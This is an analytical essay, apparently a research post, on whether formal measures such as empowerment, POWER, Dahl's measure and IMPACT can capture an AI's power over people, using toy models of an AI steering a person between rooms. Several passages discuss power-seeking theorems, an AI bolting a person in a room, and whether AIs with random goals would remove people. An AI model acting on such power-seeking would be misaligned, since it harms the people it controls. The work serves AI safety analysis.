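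The second reply seems right, and it also applies to the scores. If Dreamland has 99 states and an agent there can stay put or move to any other state in one step, the agent has 6.6 bits of empowerment and POWER of 0.99. The AI with the lamp and the obedient person has only 2 bits and 0.80, even though it can move someone and the Dreamland agent can't. As with the chairs, the result depends on which differences the modeller counts as separate states.

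Another objection is to the phrase "most reward functions", which in these theorems means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Thorstad gives the example of someone who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but this tells us very little about how likely the actual person is to rob anyone. The theorems would be more informative about an AI if its training left its goals close to random, which is an empirical question. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, who defends part of the argument that AIs will seek power, does not argue that the goals of actual AIs will be anything like random.

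Tarsney also shows that one agent can have a great deal of power without anyone else having less. In one example, some friends are ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that if anyone suggested something else, the rest would go along. Given how the others would behave, each friend has what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. This calculation treats the other friends as part of the environment, and when it is done for each friend in turn, everyone gets the highest possible score. When people want different things and will not give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others cannot prevent it, so power becomes at least partly a matter of rivalry. An AI's high score could come from either kind of situation.

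Removing people can also reduce an AI's options, as Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow considers which choices a superintelligent agent with random desires is more likely to make, and finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices later. This bias does not necessarily favour getting rid of people who might interfere, because other agents who deliberate tend to force more decisions on those around them, so a future without people might contain relatively few choices. The bias also differs from a drive for self-preservation. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. With random desires, it is more likely to play, because only playing can lead to further choices.

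Gallow finds another bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. When an act has one certain outcome, its expected value varies more from one set of desires to another than when the act spreads its probability over several outcomes. Such an act is therefore more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely to be the worst. The same fact about averages lowered POWER to 0.62 for the person who moves at random. Gallow doubts that this bias would make an AI want to remove unpredictable people. It is unclear whether a future without people would be more predictable, and trying to remove them could itself leave a lot to chance, because the outcome would depend on how they responded.

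In the lamp model, locking the person in a room can either raise or lower the AI's POWER. Suppose that before anything else happens, the AI has one chance to bolt the door of room A permanently, with the person inside. If she moves at random, bolting the door raises the AI's POWER from 0.62 to 0.67, as one would expect from the conjecture. If she always goes where the AI asks, bolting it lowers POWER from 0.80 to 0.67 and empowerment from 2 bits to 1, because the AI loses an option, as in Gallow's argument. The effect on POWER changes from a gain to a loss at the same value of q as before, about 0.65.

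When the person moves at random, the AI's empowerment is 1 bit whether or not the door is bolted. Calculating her own empowerment means treating the AI as part of the environment and her choice of room as the action. If the AI sets the lamp without regard to where she is, bolting the door reduces her empowerment from 1 bit to zero.

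## Is power over people then only the reachability of states?

There is a good case that power over people is only the part of reachability that concerns people. If the AI locks the person in, sends her home or talks her into staying late, it makes some joint states more likely and others less likely. A modeller who finds that the score misses an effect on her can expand the state to include whatever the effect changes, such as her location, her savings or her opinion of the AI. Measuring power over people would then require a better description of them, but no new concept.

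Some definitions from political science already have this form. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes one that treats power as essentially the ability to restrict outcomes, because someone whose actions cannot narrow down what happens has no control over the future. Under this definition, both lamp settings and votes would count as outcomes.

### A difference between two probabilities

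A better-known definition mentions a second person. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), takes A to have power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep right has no power over them in this sense, because they would keep right anyway. A police officer who sends them left or right at a junction where most of them would have gone straight on does have power over them. If w is something A does and x is B's response, the amount of power is

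M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w)

Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher asks him politely and the chance stays the same, M is 0. If a threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in 100, M is 0.98.

In the lamp model, the person goes to the room the AI asks for with probability q, and both probabilities come from the folded transition function. Here x is the outcome that she is in room A at the next step, and the two actions compared are asking for room A and asking for room B. Adding up the probabilities of the joint states in which she is in room A gives q when the AI asks for A and 1 − q when it asks for B, so M = 2q − 1. The table compares M with the number of bits she contributes to the AI's empowerment.

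| Probability that she complies (q) | M | Bits from her room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

Both measures are zero when her location is statistically independent of the request. They differ when she does the opposite of what the AI asks. Dahl calls this negative power, and his example is a son who would otherwise have stayed home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Empowerment is still positive in this case, because an AI that knows she is contrary can get her into room A by asking for room B.

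M also depends on which alternative the AI's action is compared with. If she would pick a room at random when the AI stayed silent, comparing a request for room A with silence would give an M of 0.4 at q = 0.9, half the figure in the table. Empowerment needs no such baseline because it takes all the AI's actions together.

Estimating M from records of behaviour is harder. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by comparing how the Senate voted when each of them favoured a bill and when each opposed it. A senator who merely guessed the majority's view and voted with it would have ranked near the top. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. A transition function avoids it if its probabilities describe the effects of the AI's actions, not just what tends to accompany them.

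Dahl doubted that a single number could combine how many people someone influences, in what respects and how reliably. He could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without treating the two groups and their responses as comparable. Empowerment produces a single number by counting distinguishable outcomes. A teacher who can summon each of ten students separately gets ten bits from them, but only one bit if they can only all come or all stay away.

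None of this yet counts against reducing power over people to reachability, because M was derived directly from the folded model. But the definition concerns what B does, while the calculation used the room the person ends up in.

### Walking and riding a conveyor

In the walking world, the AI names a room over the intercom and the person always walks there. She could walk to the other room instead, and she would end up there if she did. In the conveyor world there is no intercom, and a belt covering the floor takes her to the room the AI selects. She can't tell which room it is, so she tosses a coin and sets off towards A or B, but the belt takes her to the selected room whichever way she walks. In both worlds the AI acts first in each step, she acts second, and the AI also controls the lamp.

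After folding, the probability that she ends up in room A when the AI chooses it is

Walking world: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Conveyor world: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

In each product, the first number is the probability that she sets off towards a room (A, then B), and the second is the probability that she then ends up in A. The average is 1 in both worlds, in the walking world because she never takes the action that would lead elsewhere, and in the conveyor world because neither action leads elsewhere. The same holds for room B and for both lamp settings, so the two folded transition functions are identical and every folded measure gives the same result for both worlds. The worlds differ only in channels that begin or end at her action.

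| | Walking world | Conveyor world |
|---|---|---|
| Joint states the AI can bring about with certainty | 4 | 4 |
| AI's folded empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| AI's POWER | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| From the AI's action to her room | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| From the AI's action to her action | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| From her action to her room | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Her control of her own room is her empowerment with the AI treated as part of her environment, so it counts every action she could take, even those she never takes. If it were calculated from her actual policy instead, the difference between the two worlds would disappear. Once we know the request, knowing an obedient person's action adds no information about where she will be, so the figure would be 0 bits in the walking world too. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that an assistant can reduce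 this kind of control without making any state unreachable, so reachability measures can miss the loss.

Suppose the person is replaced with a delivery trolley that goes to whichever room the AI sends it to. The joint states are now the lamp settings and the trolley's possible locations, and the folded transition function is again the same. The AI still has 2 bits of empowerment and POWER of 0.80. M for the trolley's being in room A is 1, as it was for the person in both worlds. The formula for M allows trolleys as well as people. Dahl excludes trolleys by stipulating that power is a relation among people, though he acknowledges that in everyday speech the word also covers relations with objects.

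His formula does distinguish the two worlds if x is something the person does. If x is her setting off towards room A, M is 1 − 0 = 1 in the walking world and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the conveyor world. These probabilities cannot be calculated from the folded transition function, because folding has summed over that action.

The AI in the conveyor world still has power over her. It decides where she goes and she can do nothing about it, which many people would consider the worse position. Power over a person includes the ability to affect what happens to them as well as what they do. The conveyor lets the AI affect only what happens to her, while the intercom also lets it affect what she does, but the folded score is 2 bits in both cases.

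### From one agent's actions to another's

Several researchers have defined channels between agents, and they usually call the capacity of such a channel transfer empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* models a human and a robot together and distinguishes three capacities. Robot empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the robot's actions to its sensors, and it treats the human as part of the robot's surroundings, as a folded measure does. Human empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's sensors. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors.

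In one simulation, a robot switches itself off when a human comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around the human at that distance, because there the human can stop the robot by stepping towards it or leave it running by stepping away. In another simulation, the robot copies the human's movements whenever it can see the human, and transfer empowerment is high wherever it has a line of sight. The human's influence here passes through the robot's perception and response, but in other cases it can pass directly through the world, as when someone pushes the robot aside.

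A channel that ends at another agent's sensors combines these two routes. Suppose the person in the lamp model can sense only which room she is in. Transfer empowerment from the AI to her is then 1 bit in both worlds, although the influence passes through her decision in the walking world and bypasses it in the conveyor world. If she can also see the lamp, it is 2 bits in both worlds, the same as the AI's own empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* notes more generally that human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment, which both start from the human's actions, are equal if the human and the robot both sense everything.

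van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, move the end of the channel from the other agent's sensors to its next action. For the AI and the person, their version is

Transfer empowerment(s) = max over p(a_AI) of I(a_AI; a_H | s)

where a_H is her action after the AI has acted. They reason that agents usually control their own actions, so influence on an action has to pass through the other agent's sensors and policy. This is the quantity that was 1 bit in the walking world and 0 in the conveyor world. If she complies nine times in ten, it is 0.53 bits.

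Agents that train together can come to rely on their partners' habits and then fail when a partner changes. To improve cooperation, van der Heiden and colleagues add transfer empowerment to an agent's reward so that it learns to respond to what its partner actually does. They report faster learning and higher success rates in three simulated tasks. The reward goes to the agent being influenced, which learns to be easier to influence. They do not judge whether the influence is good for that agent and rely on the task reward to select useful responses.

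They also define joint empowerment, the capacity from all the agents' actions together to the next state, which takes less computation in large groups. It is 2 bits in both worlds, so it does not distinguish the walking world, where the AI sets the lamp and the person sets her room, from the conveyor world, where the AI sets both.

Transfer empowerment is a capacity, so it measures the influence the AI could have. Social influence, an earlier measure by Jaques and colleagues, uses the mutual information between the actions the agents actually take. If the AI in the walking world asks for room A at every step, social influence is zero, because neither its action nor hers ever varies. Transfer empowerment is still 1 bit, because she would go to room B if the AI asked. This makes transfer empowerment more useful for judging how much power an AI has before it uses that power.

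*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* recommends that robots maximise transfer empowerment from the human to the robot and generally avoid the reverse. One reason is that control of a shared variable is a limited resource, so if one agent has full control, the other has none. In the simulation with the automatic shutdown, the robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring where the human gains influence over it. The conveyor world also fits the description of control as a limited resource, since the AI has 1 bit of control over her room and she has none. The walking world doesn't, because each of them has 1 bit. The AI's influence there depends on her using her control as it asks, and would vanish if she started choosing at random. Two capacities can therefore both be at their maximum when each assumes a fixed policy for the other agent.

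A designer can also combine the capacities in one objective. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes computer-game opponents that raise their own empowerment while lowering the player's. It also uses transfer empowerment, which is the opponent's potential influence on what the player senses.

A model can include several agents without measuring the power they have over one another. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, every agent has its own actions and state, and the equations contain a term for how much each agent's actions move every other agent. But each agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own future state, and the other agents' actions enter as interference that lowers it. The paper says that empowerment could in principle also measure influence over others, but leaves that for future work.

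### Plasticity

The same channel can be described from the person's side, as her capacity to be influenced. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as the information that can flow from its observations to its later actions, and prove that it equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) compares the two definitions. Empowerment is a maximum over ways the agent might act in a fixed environment, while plasticity is a maximum over environments that a fixed agent might face. The person's plasticity is an upper limit on the AI's influence over her actions, since the AI is one of the things that might shape what she observes.

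Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. In the walking world, the person has 1 bit of each with respect to the choice of room. In the conveyor world she has neither, because she decides by coin toss and her decision changes nothing. By this test she is an agent in the walking world but, as far as the room is concerned, not in the conveyor world.

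The trolley would also pass the test if the modeller treated its motor as the thing that acts. The motor's direction depends on the AI's command (1 bit), and the trolley's location depends on the motor's direction (1 bit), as with the walking person. Abel and colleagues note that agents and environments are symmetric in their formalism, so swapping actions and observations turns one into the other. The modeller has to decide which variables are somebody's actions, and cannot use information theory to determine whether that somebody is a person.

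### Dividing up an outcome with IMPACT

IMPACT, in capitals like POWER, divides the variation in an outcome among the players of a game. Jacob Stavrianos, writing as midco, proposed it in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal post that came out of work on POWER. The method fixes every player's strategy, as folding does, but keeps each player's action as a variable. It draws the game as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead to each variable from the variables it directly depends on. For a chosen numerical outcome O and a variable v,

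IMPACT(v) = E[O | v and its direct causes] − E[O | its direct causes]

The IMPACT of v is how much learning v changes the expected outcome for someone who already knows what led to v. It varies with the value v takes, and its variance indicates its size. midco proves that the variances for different variables cannot add up to more than the variance of the outcome, so IMPACT is scarce in a way that empowerment is not.

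One example shows why direct causes are included. A referee tosses a coin, all the players shout the result, and everyone wins if the coin lands heads. Shouting "heads" correlates perfectly with winning, like the chameleon's votes, but the coin has all the IMPACT and the shouts have none, because the coin already determines them. In another example, everyone tosses a coin and the group wins if the number of heads is odd. No single toss changes the chance of winning, so nobody has any IMPACT even though the tosses together decide the result.

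In the lamp model, let O be 1 if the person ends up in room A and 0 otherwise. If the AI chooses each room half the time, the variance of O is 0.25. The table shows how IMPACT divides this variance when the person, or the belt, follows the AI's choice either every time or nine times in ten.

| Variance of IMPACT | Walking, always | Conveyor, always | Walking, 9 in 10 | Conveyor, 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
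| AI's choice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Her action | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Faults in the belt | – | 0 | – | 0.09 |

With perfect compliance, IMPACT on her location is the same in both worlds, because an obedient person's action adds no variation of its own. With imperfect compliance, the remaining variance of 0.09 comes from her in the walking world and from the machinery in the conveyor world. A folded model would treat both as noise. If the outcome O is instead 1 when she sets off towards room A, IMPACT differs between the worlds even with perfect compliance, because the AI's choice contributes a variance of 0.25 in the walking world and 0 in the conveyor world.

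Like social influence, IMPACT describes the strategies the players actually follow, so an AI that always asks for room A has no IMPACT. In a reply to comments, midco suspects that IMPACT is analogous to the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's gains among its members. The post conjectures, but does not prove, a link between IMPACT and changes in POWER.

### Putting her action into the state

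Someone who thinks power over people is just reachability can reply that the state description in the two worlds left out too much. If the next state also records which way she set off, the folded transition functions differ. Her direction always matches the room the AI chose in the walking world, but only half the time in the conveyor world.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* makes a case for doing this. It models an AI adviser that can only send messages. The person follows a message with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The adviser's power over one step is how far its messages can shift the joint probabilities of her action and the next state. If a message directs an action she would not have taken, the shift is exactly ε, so an adviser she follows 30 per cent of the time has a power of 0.3. The paper's worked example has only one task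 state, which her actions cannot change. A measure based only on the next state would therefore give the adviser zero power even if she followed every message.

Recording the action makes the information available, but the usual scores still don't measure the AI's influence over it. Empowerment in the lamp model remains 2 bits in both worlds, because her direction duplicates what the room already shows in the walking world and is noise in the conveyor world. POWER, with an independent reward for each of the eight states, stays at 0.80 in the walking world and falls to about 0.71 in the conveyor world, but the drop comes from the coin toss. If she always set off towards room A regardless of the AI, POWER in the conveyor world would be 0.80 again, and the AI would still have no influence over her action. The modeller has to measure that influence separately, by computing the capacity of the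 channel to her action.

Even this richer state leaves out whether she could have gone elsewhere. Suppose she hears the request and walks where it asks, but a belt would have taken her there whichever way she walked. Her direction and her room always match the request, as in the walking world. The folded transition function is the same in both worlds, even with her action recorded, and so is the AI's channel to her action. But her own control over her room is 1 bit without the belt and 0 with it.

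If she disobeyed occasionally, the record would show whether the belt was there, because her room would match her direction without the belt and the request with it. In general, a modeller can recover the effects of each of her actions from a model that records them, provided she takes each one with positive probability in every state and after every action the AI might take. If a person always obeys, or never tries the door, the probabilities of what actually happens don't show what would happen if she acted differently. To find that out, the modeller needs the original transition function, with her action as a separate input. The modeller also needs this function to measure what she could secure against the worst the AI might do.

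Reachability can therefore measure power over people only if the model includes people's actions. To measure the AI's influence on what a person does, the model has to treat her action as an outcome. It also has to treat her action as an input that can vary while the AI's action stays the same, because otherwise it can't represent her ability to do otherwise.

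## What is lost when people respond to the AI's strategy?

Whether a modeller can treat a person as part of the environment depends on what that person responds to. The night worker at the loading bay responds to the AI's past actions, which the modeller can add to the state. Another person might respond to the AI's whole policy, including the parts it has never acted on, because she has read how the system works, has dealt with copies of it or is good at predicting it. She and the AI might also be learning how to deal with each other at the same time, so that each adapts to behaviour the other is about to change.

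A power measure compares the policies an AI could follow, assuming that the environment, including the people in it, works the same way under all of them. This assumption fails if people respond to the policy itself. If the AI and the people are both learning, how the environment works may also change over time.

### Three people with the same habit

Suppose the AI moves a robot around the building and wants it to be in the same room as a particular person. Every evening, she and the AI each choose room A or room B at the same moment. She was in room A on ninety of the hundred evenings before the robot arrived.

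Let p be the probability that the AI sends the robot to room A. If her habit is fixed, they meet with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). The AI does best by always choosing room A, which succeeds with probability 0.9.

Now suppose she wants to avoid the robot and knows p, but not which room the AI will pick tonight. She goes to the room the robot is less likely to visit, so the probability that they meet is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The AI can raise this to at most 0.5, by tossing a fair coin to choose the room. If she wants to meet the robot instead, she goes to the likelier room, and the AI can raise the probability to 1 by always choosing the same room.

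| Probability that the AI chooses room A (p) | They meet: fixed habit | They meet: she avoids it | They meet: she seeks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

The hundred evenings of records fit all three people, since there was no robot to seek or avoid. Records from evenings with the robot might not distinguish them either. A designer might have the AI choose its room by coin toss to collect unbiased data. The person would then meet the robot half the time whichever room she picked, so she would have no reason to drop her old habit, whatever she thought of the robot. The three people would behave differently only once the AI started to favour a room, which is what the data would lead it to do.

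No single MDP could produce the column for the person who avoids the robot. In a one-step MDP, the result of randomizing between two actions is the average of their results, weighted by the probability of each action. The results for the person with a fixed habit fit this rule, because 0.5 is halfway between 0.9 and 0.1. When the person avoids the robot, choosing either room with certainty gives 0, but choosing each with equal probability gives 0.5.

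*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar example, a philosophical puzzle called Death in Damascus. Someone must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who can predict their policy, will wait in the city where he expects to find them. The only optimal policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, whereas every MDP has an optimal policy that does not randomise.

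### An environment that changes with the policy

To include responses of this sort, a modeller has to let the person's policy depend on the AI's policy, π:

P_π(s′ | s, a_AI) = Σ over a_H of π_H(a_H | s, π) × P(s′ | s, a_AI, a_H)

This gives a different transition function for each π, though it looks like the folding formula. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) expresses the same idea with a dependence function, which takes an agent's policy and returns the policies of everyone whose behaviour depends on it. Mandal (2026) states the consequence in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*: "There is no longer a single MDP".

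The definitions of empowerment and POWER then no longer fit. Suppose the state records only whether the person and the robot met. Empowerment is the capacity of a fixed channel, and with her habit fixed it is 0.53 bits. If she responds to p, each value of p produces a different channel, so there is no single capacity to calculate. If we maximize mutual information over p anyway, it approaches 1 bit as p approaches 0.5. This happens whether she seeks the robot or avoids it, because in both cases she settles on one room and the AI's choice decides whether they meet.

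POWER has a similar difficulty. With independent rewards between 0 and 1 for meeting and for staying apart, the folded figure is 0.63. If the person knows the AI's strategy for each goal and responds to it, POWER is 0.58, again for both people. Someone who wants to meet the robot helps the AI when its goal is to meet her and frustrates it when its goal is to stay away. POWER averages over goals, giving these two cases equal weight.

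Responses to a policy need not be rational or hostile. Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car. In a hypothetical experiment, the car drives carefully on some days and assertively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving would probably do better, since it prevents accidents and adds only a little time. But once many such cars are on the road, drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks and cut in front of them. Bell and colleagues cite reports that drivers already bully timid self-driving cars. The experiment would miss this response because it measures the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of a policy that other drivers can learn.

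They give a small numerical model that can represent this situation. Whatever other drivers expect, a careful action earns the car 5 more than an assertive one. But a car that is always assertive earns 10, while one that is always careful earns 5, because other drivers treat the two cars differently. Bell and colleagues prove that an agent which learns the value of each action from experience can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy. In this model, the only such policy is to always be careful, so a learner that settles earns 5.

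It isn't obvious whether a measure of the car's power should then be based on 5 or 10. It should be 10 if power is what the car could get by adopting some policy and being known for it, but 5 if power is what the car will get once it has finished optimising against other drivers' expectations. In an MDP the two values are the same, so this choice doesn't arise. The Bellman optimality equation, which is normally used to compute optimal values, also fails in the car's case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives such results as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of learning the value of each action in an environment assumed to be fixed.

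In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) distinguish two kinds of policy. A performatively optimal policy does best when we count the changes it causes in the environment. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment it creates, so an agent that treats that environment as fixed has no reason to change it. The usual way to find a stable policy is to deploy one, observe how people respond, find the best policy for the new environment and repeat. Mandal and colleagues show that a version of this procedure converges if the environment changes smoothly enough with the policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier extensions of the framework all aimed at stable policies, which may be worse than the optimal one.

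The person who avoids the robot changes her behaviour abruptly, going to room B whenever p is above 0.5 and to room A whenever it is below. If the AI starts with room A, she moves to B. It retrains and chooses B, and she moves back to A, so the cycle never ends. Mandal proves that an agent can always reach a weaker, local form of stability, in which no small adjustment looks worthwhile, by drawing its policy at random from a suitable mixture. But he also constructs an environment in which, for any mixture, some quite different policy looks better by a margin that does not shrink to zero.

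### The Lucas critique

Economists argued about the same problem in the 1970s. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised economists for estimating how households and firms behave from past data, then holding that behaviour fixed when simulating a new government policy. People had chosen the behaviour partly in light of the old policy, so it could change under the new one. Lucas proposed replacing the fixed behavioural parameters θ with a function θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule. Treating a person as part of the AI's environment likewise uses a fixed θ where the model may need θ(λ), with λ describing the AI's strategy.

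One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Sellers produce more when the price of their own goods rises relative to other prices, but they cannot observe the general price level and have to estimate it. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 per cent and one year it is 3 per cent. Sellers mistake part of the unexpected rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. In data from many such years, higher inflation reliably goes with higher output. If the government then raises average inflation to 3 per cent permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

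Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over a few quarters, but he denied that this was any evidence that they could reliably compare policies. The same distinction applies to a transition function with people folded into it. The function could accurately predict what a person does every evening while the AI keeps to its present policy, and the AI's score could still be badly wrong, because the score depends mostly on policies the AI has never followed.

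His remedy was to study policies that people know about. He argued that people's responses become predictable when they and the observer agree on which policy is in force, so governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell them what the policy is. For an AI, this would mean collecting data on how people behave under several policies that they have been told about. A developer who updates the system without notice can't collect such data from it.

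This matters more in some cases than in others. Bell and colleagues expect that most real situations will depend only partly on the AI's policy, because most of a car's surroundings, for example, respond to what the car does and not to its policy. In the office building, treating a person as part of the environment is probably harmless if they are holding a door open for the trolley, but much less safe if they are negotiating with the AI over who gets the lift.

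### Giving up options to gain power

When others respond to an agent's policy, the agent can gain by removing some of its own options. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off than not buying. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

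The tactic works only if the seller knows about the commitment and the buyer cannot undo it. The seller could still defeat it by finding the third party and paying a modest sum for the buyer's release. If she has committed herself to $19,000 before hearing of his bet, there is no sale. Schelling also notes that someone who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter them from making their own.

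A forum discussion of POWER describes a similar case, the sale of a used car. The buyer and the seller would both accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. The buyer publicly binds himself to pay no more than $5,000, and the seller's best reply is to accept that price. To apply the measures, suppose that offers come in whole thousands up to $10,000, and that the seller has so far refused every offer below $8,000 and accepted the rest. The state records only whether there is a sale and at what price.

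| | Buyer uncommitted | Buyer committed, seller's habit fixed | Buyer committed, seller responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the buyer can bring about | No sale, or a sale at $8,000, $9,000 or $10,000 | No sale | No sale, or a sale at $5,000 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Lowest price at which he can buy | $8,000 | – | $5,000 |

With the seller's habit fixed, the commitment seems to leave the buyer with nothing. Letting the seller respond corrects the price, but the buyer still scores as less powerful than before on both measures, even though he now saves $3,000. This is because both measures count it as a loss that he can no longer pay $9,000 or $10,000. POWER's average includes buyers who want to pay as much as possible, whereas bargaining strength concerns a buyer who wants to pay little. To get the ranking right, the measure would have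 to take account of what the buyer wants, as well as model the seller better.

Stavrianos's post *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* defined each player's POWER given the strategies of the others. In the comments, Turner raised a related problem using the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If you are convinced that your opponent will tear off the steering wheel, you have to swerve. Turner described such an opponent as coming first in "logical time", meaning that you have to treat their decision as settled when you make your own, whichever of you acts first by the clock. He called the problem intriguing but left it out of scope because he and Stavrianos wanted to understand competition over resources.

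A driver without a steering wheel has only one action left, and therefore zero empowerment. The careful self-driving car can stop for anyone, which is an extra option by any of these measures, but other drivers cut in because they know it will stop. AI systems may also be able to make believable commitments more easily than people, since a developer can publish a program and let anyone check that it contains no instruction to swerve.

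### When both sides are learning

In principle, a person who learns by a fixed rule is just another case of history dependence. The mistake in practice is to treat her current habit as permanent. Multi-agent learning researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because each learner's environment keeps changing. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, warn that a robot that treats its human partner as stationary may unintentionally change the partner's policy. The pair can then drift or oscillate between ways of working together without settling on one.

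They tested this in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks have to make the same one of three salads without communicating. Agents trained with partners that never adapted succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with such partners. With simulated partners that did adapt, five existing methods succeeded between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. The drop occurred without a conflict of interest, since the cooks do not oppose each other.

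Biswas and colleagues then trained agents in stages. They first trained a set of partners to adapt to simple fixed cooks, then froze those partners and trained the robot with them. Trained this way, the same five methods succeeded 68 to 92 per cent of the time with new adaptive partners. In a study with 25 people, the robot trained in stages completed 79.6 per cent of its episodes, compared with 52.0 per cent for the strongest existing method trained in the usual way. Its success rate also rose over the five episodes of a round, while the other robot's stayed flat.

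The simulated comparison somewhat favours training in stages, because the test partners came from the same process as the training partners. The human study avoids this problem, but it is small and compares only two robots. Training in stages is still a form of folding, because the partners' policies are frozen and respond to what the robot has done in the game so far. The results therefore show that leaving a person's adaptation out of the model can make a large difference, and that including it recovers much of the loss. We cannot tell from them what happens with people who have studied the robot's policy.

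Modelling a person's behaviour as fixed can also hide the AI's influence over them. In the simulations, the robot trained in stages usually picked a salad before its partner did, and the partner then adopted the robot's choice in 84 per cent of those episodes. An AI that accounts for people adjusting to it can lead them, which would be impossible if their behaviour never changed.

Training both cooks together from the start did not solve the problem. Agents trained this way always succeeded with their training partners, but less than a fifth of the time with partners from other training runs. Each pair had developed its own conventions, so even two agents that had settled on the same salad often failed to work together.

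### Does a much faster learner see people standing still?

The best defence of folding people into the environment is that a powerful AI may learn far faster than they do. A person's habits would hardly change while the AI works out its best policy, much as the natural world hardly changes while a person learns to live in it. On this view, a fixed π_H is a good approximation that improves as the AI gets faster. The experiments on POWER that freeze the person's policy rest on this argument. This argument suits an AI vastly faster than people better than it suits the slower AIs that come before it.

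Even in the limiting case, the result depends on the measure's time horizon. Suppose the person who wants to avoid the robot keeps her old habit for five evenings, after which she knows the AI's strategy and the AI can do no better than toss a coin. With a discount factor of 0.99, those five evenings carry only about 5 per cent of the total weight, so the AI's average success is 0.52, compared with 0.9 under folding. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0.66. Treating people's habits as fixed is therefore least accurate over long horizons, which matter most in worries about AI power.

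Five rounds is not implausible. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports how many rounds players of a repeated game took to recover after their opponent changed strategy. On average, people took 5.4 rounds, language models took 3.7, and people playing against an AI took 4.9. The task is simple, and the results provide little evidence about more capable systems. But counting in rounds is informative because, however fast an AI thinks between rounds, it has to wait for the person's next move to learn how she has changed.

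People can also change their behaviour without learning gradually. Lucas called the hope that behaviour would shift slowly after a policy change "both false and misleading". His example is a temporary income tax surcharge. People who know it is temporary keep spending much as before, so the share of their after-tax income that they spend jumps at once. Similarly, someone who reads that the robot always goes to room A can avoid it on the first evening.

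A further objection is that people can gain from an AI's speed. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a company that updates a predictive model while the people it classifies adjust their behaviour. If the company updates much faster than they do, it reaches its best response before they next move. The people can then choose their behaviour with that response in mind, which makes them the leaders and the company the follower. The paper gives the example of ride-share drivers who exploit a pricing algorithm's speed by logging off together, waiting for it to react to the apparent shortage and returning when fares have risen.

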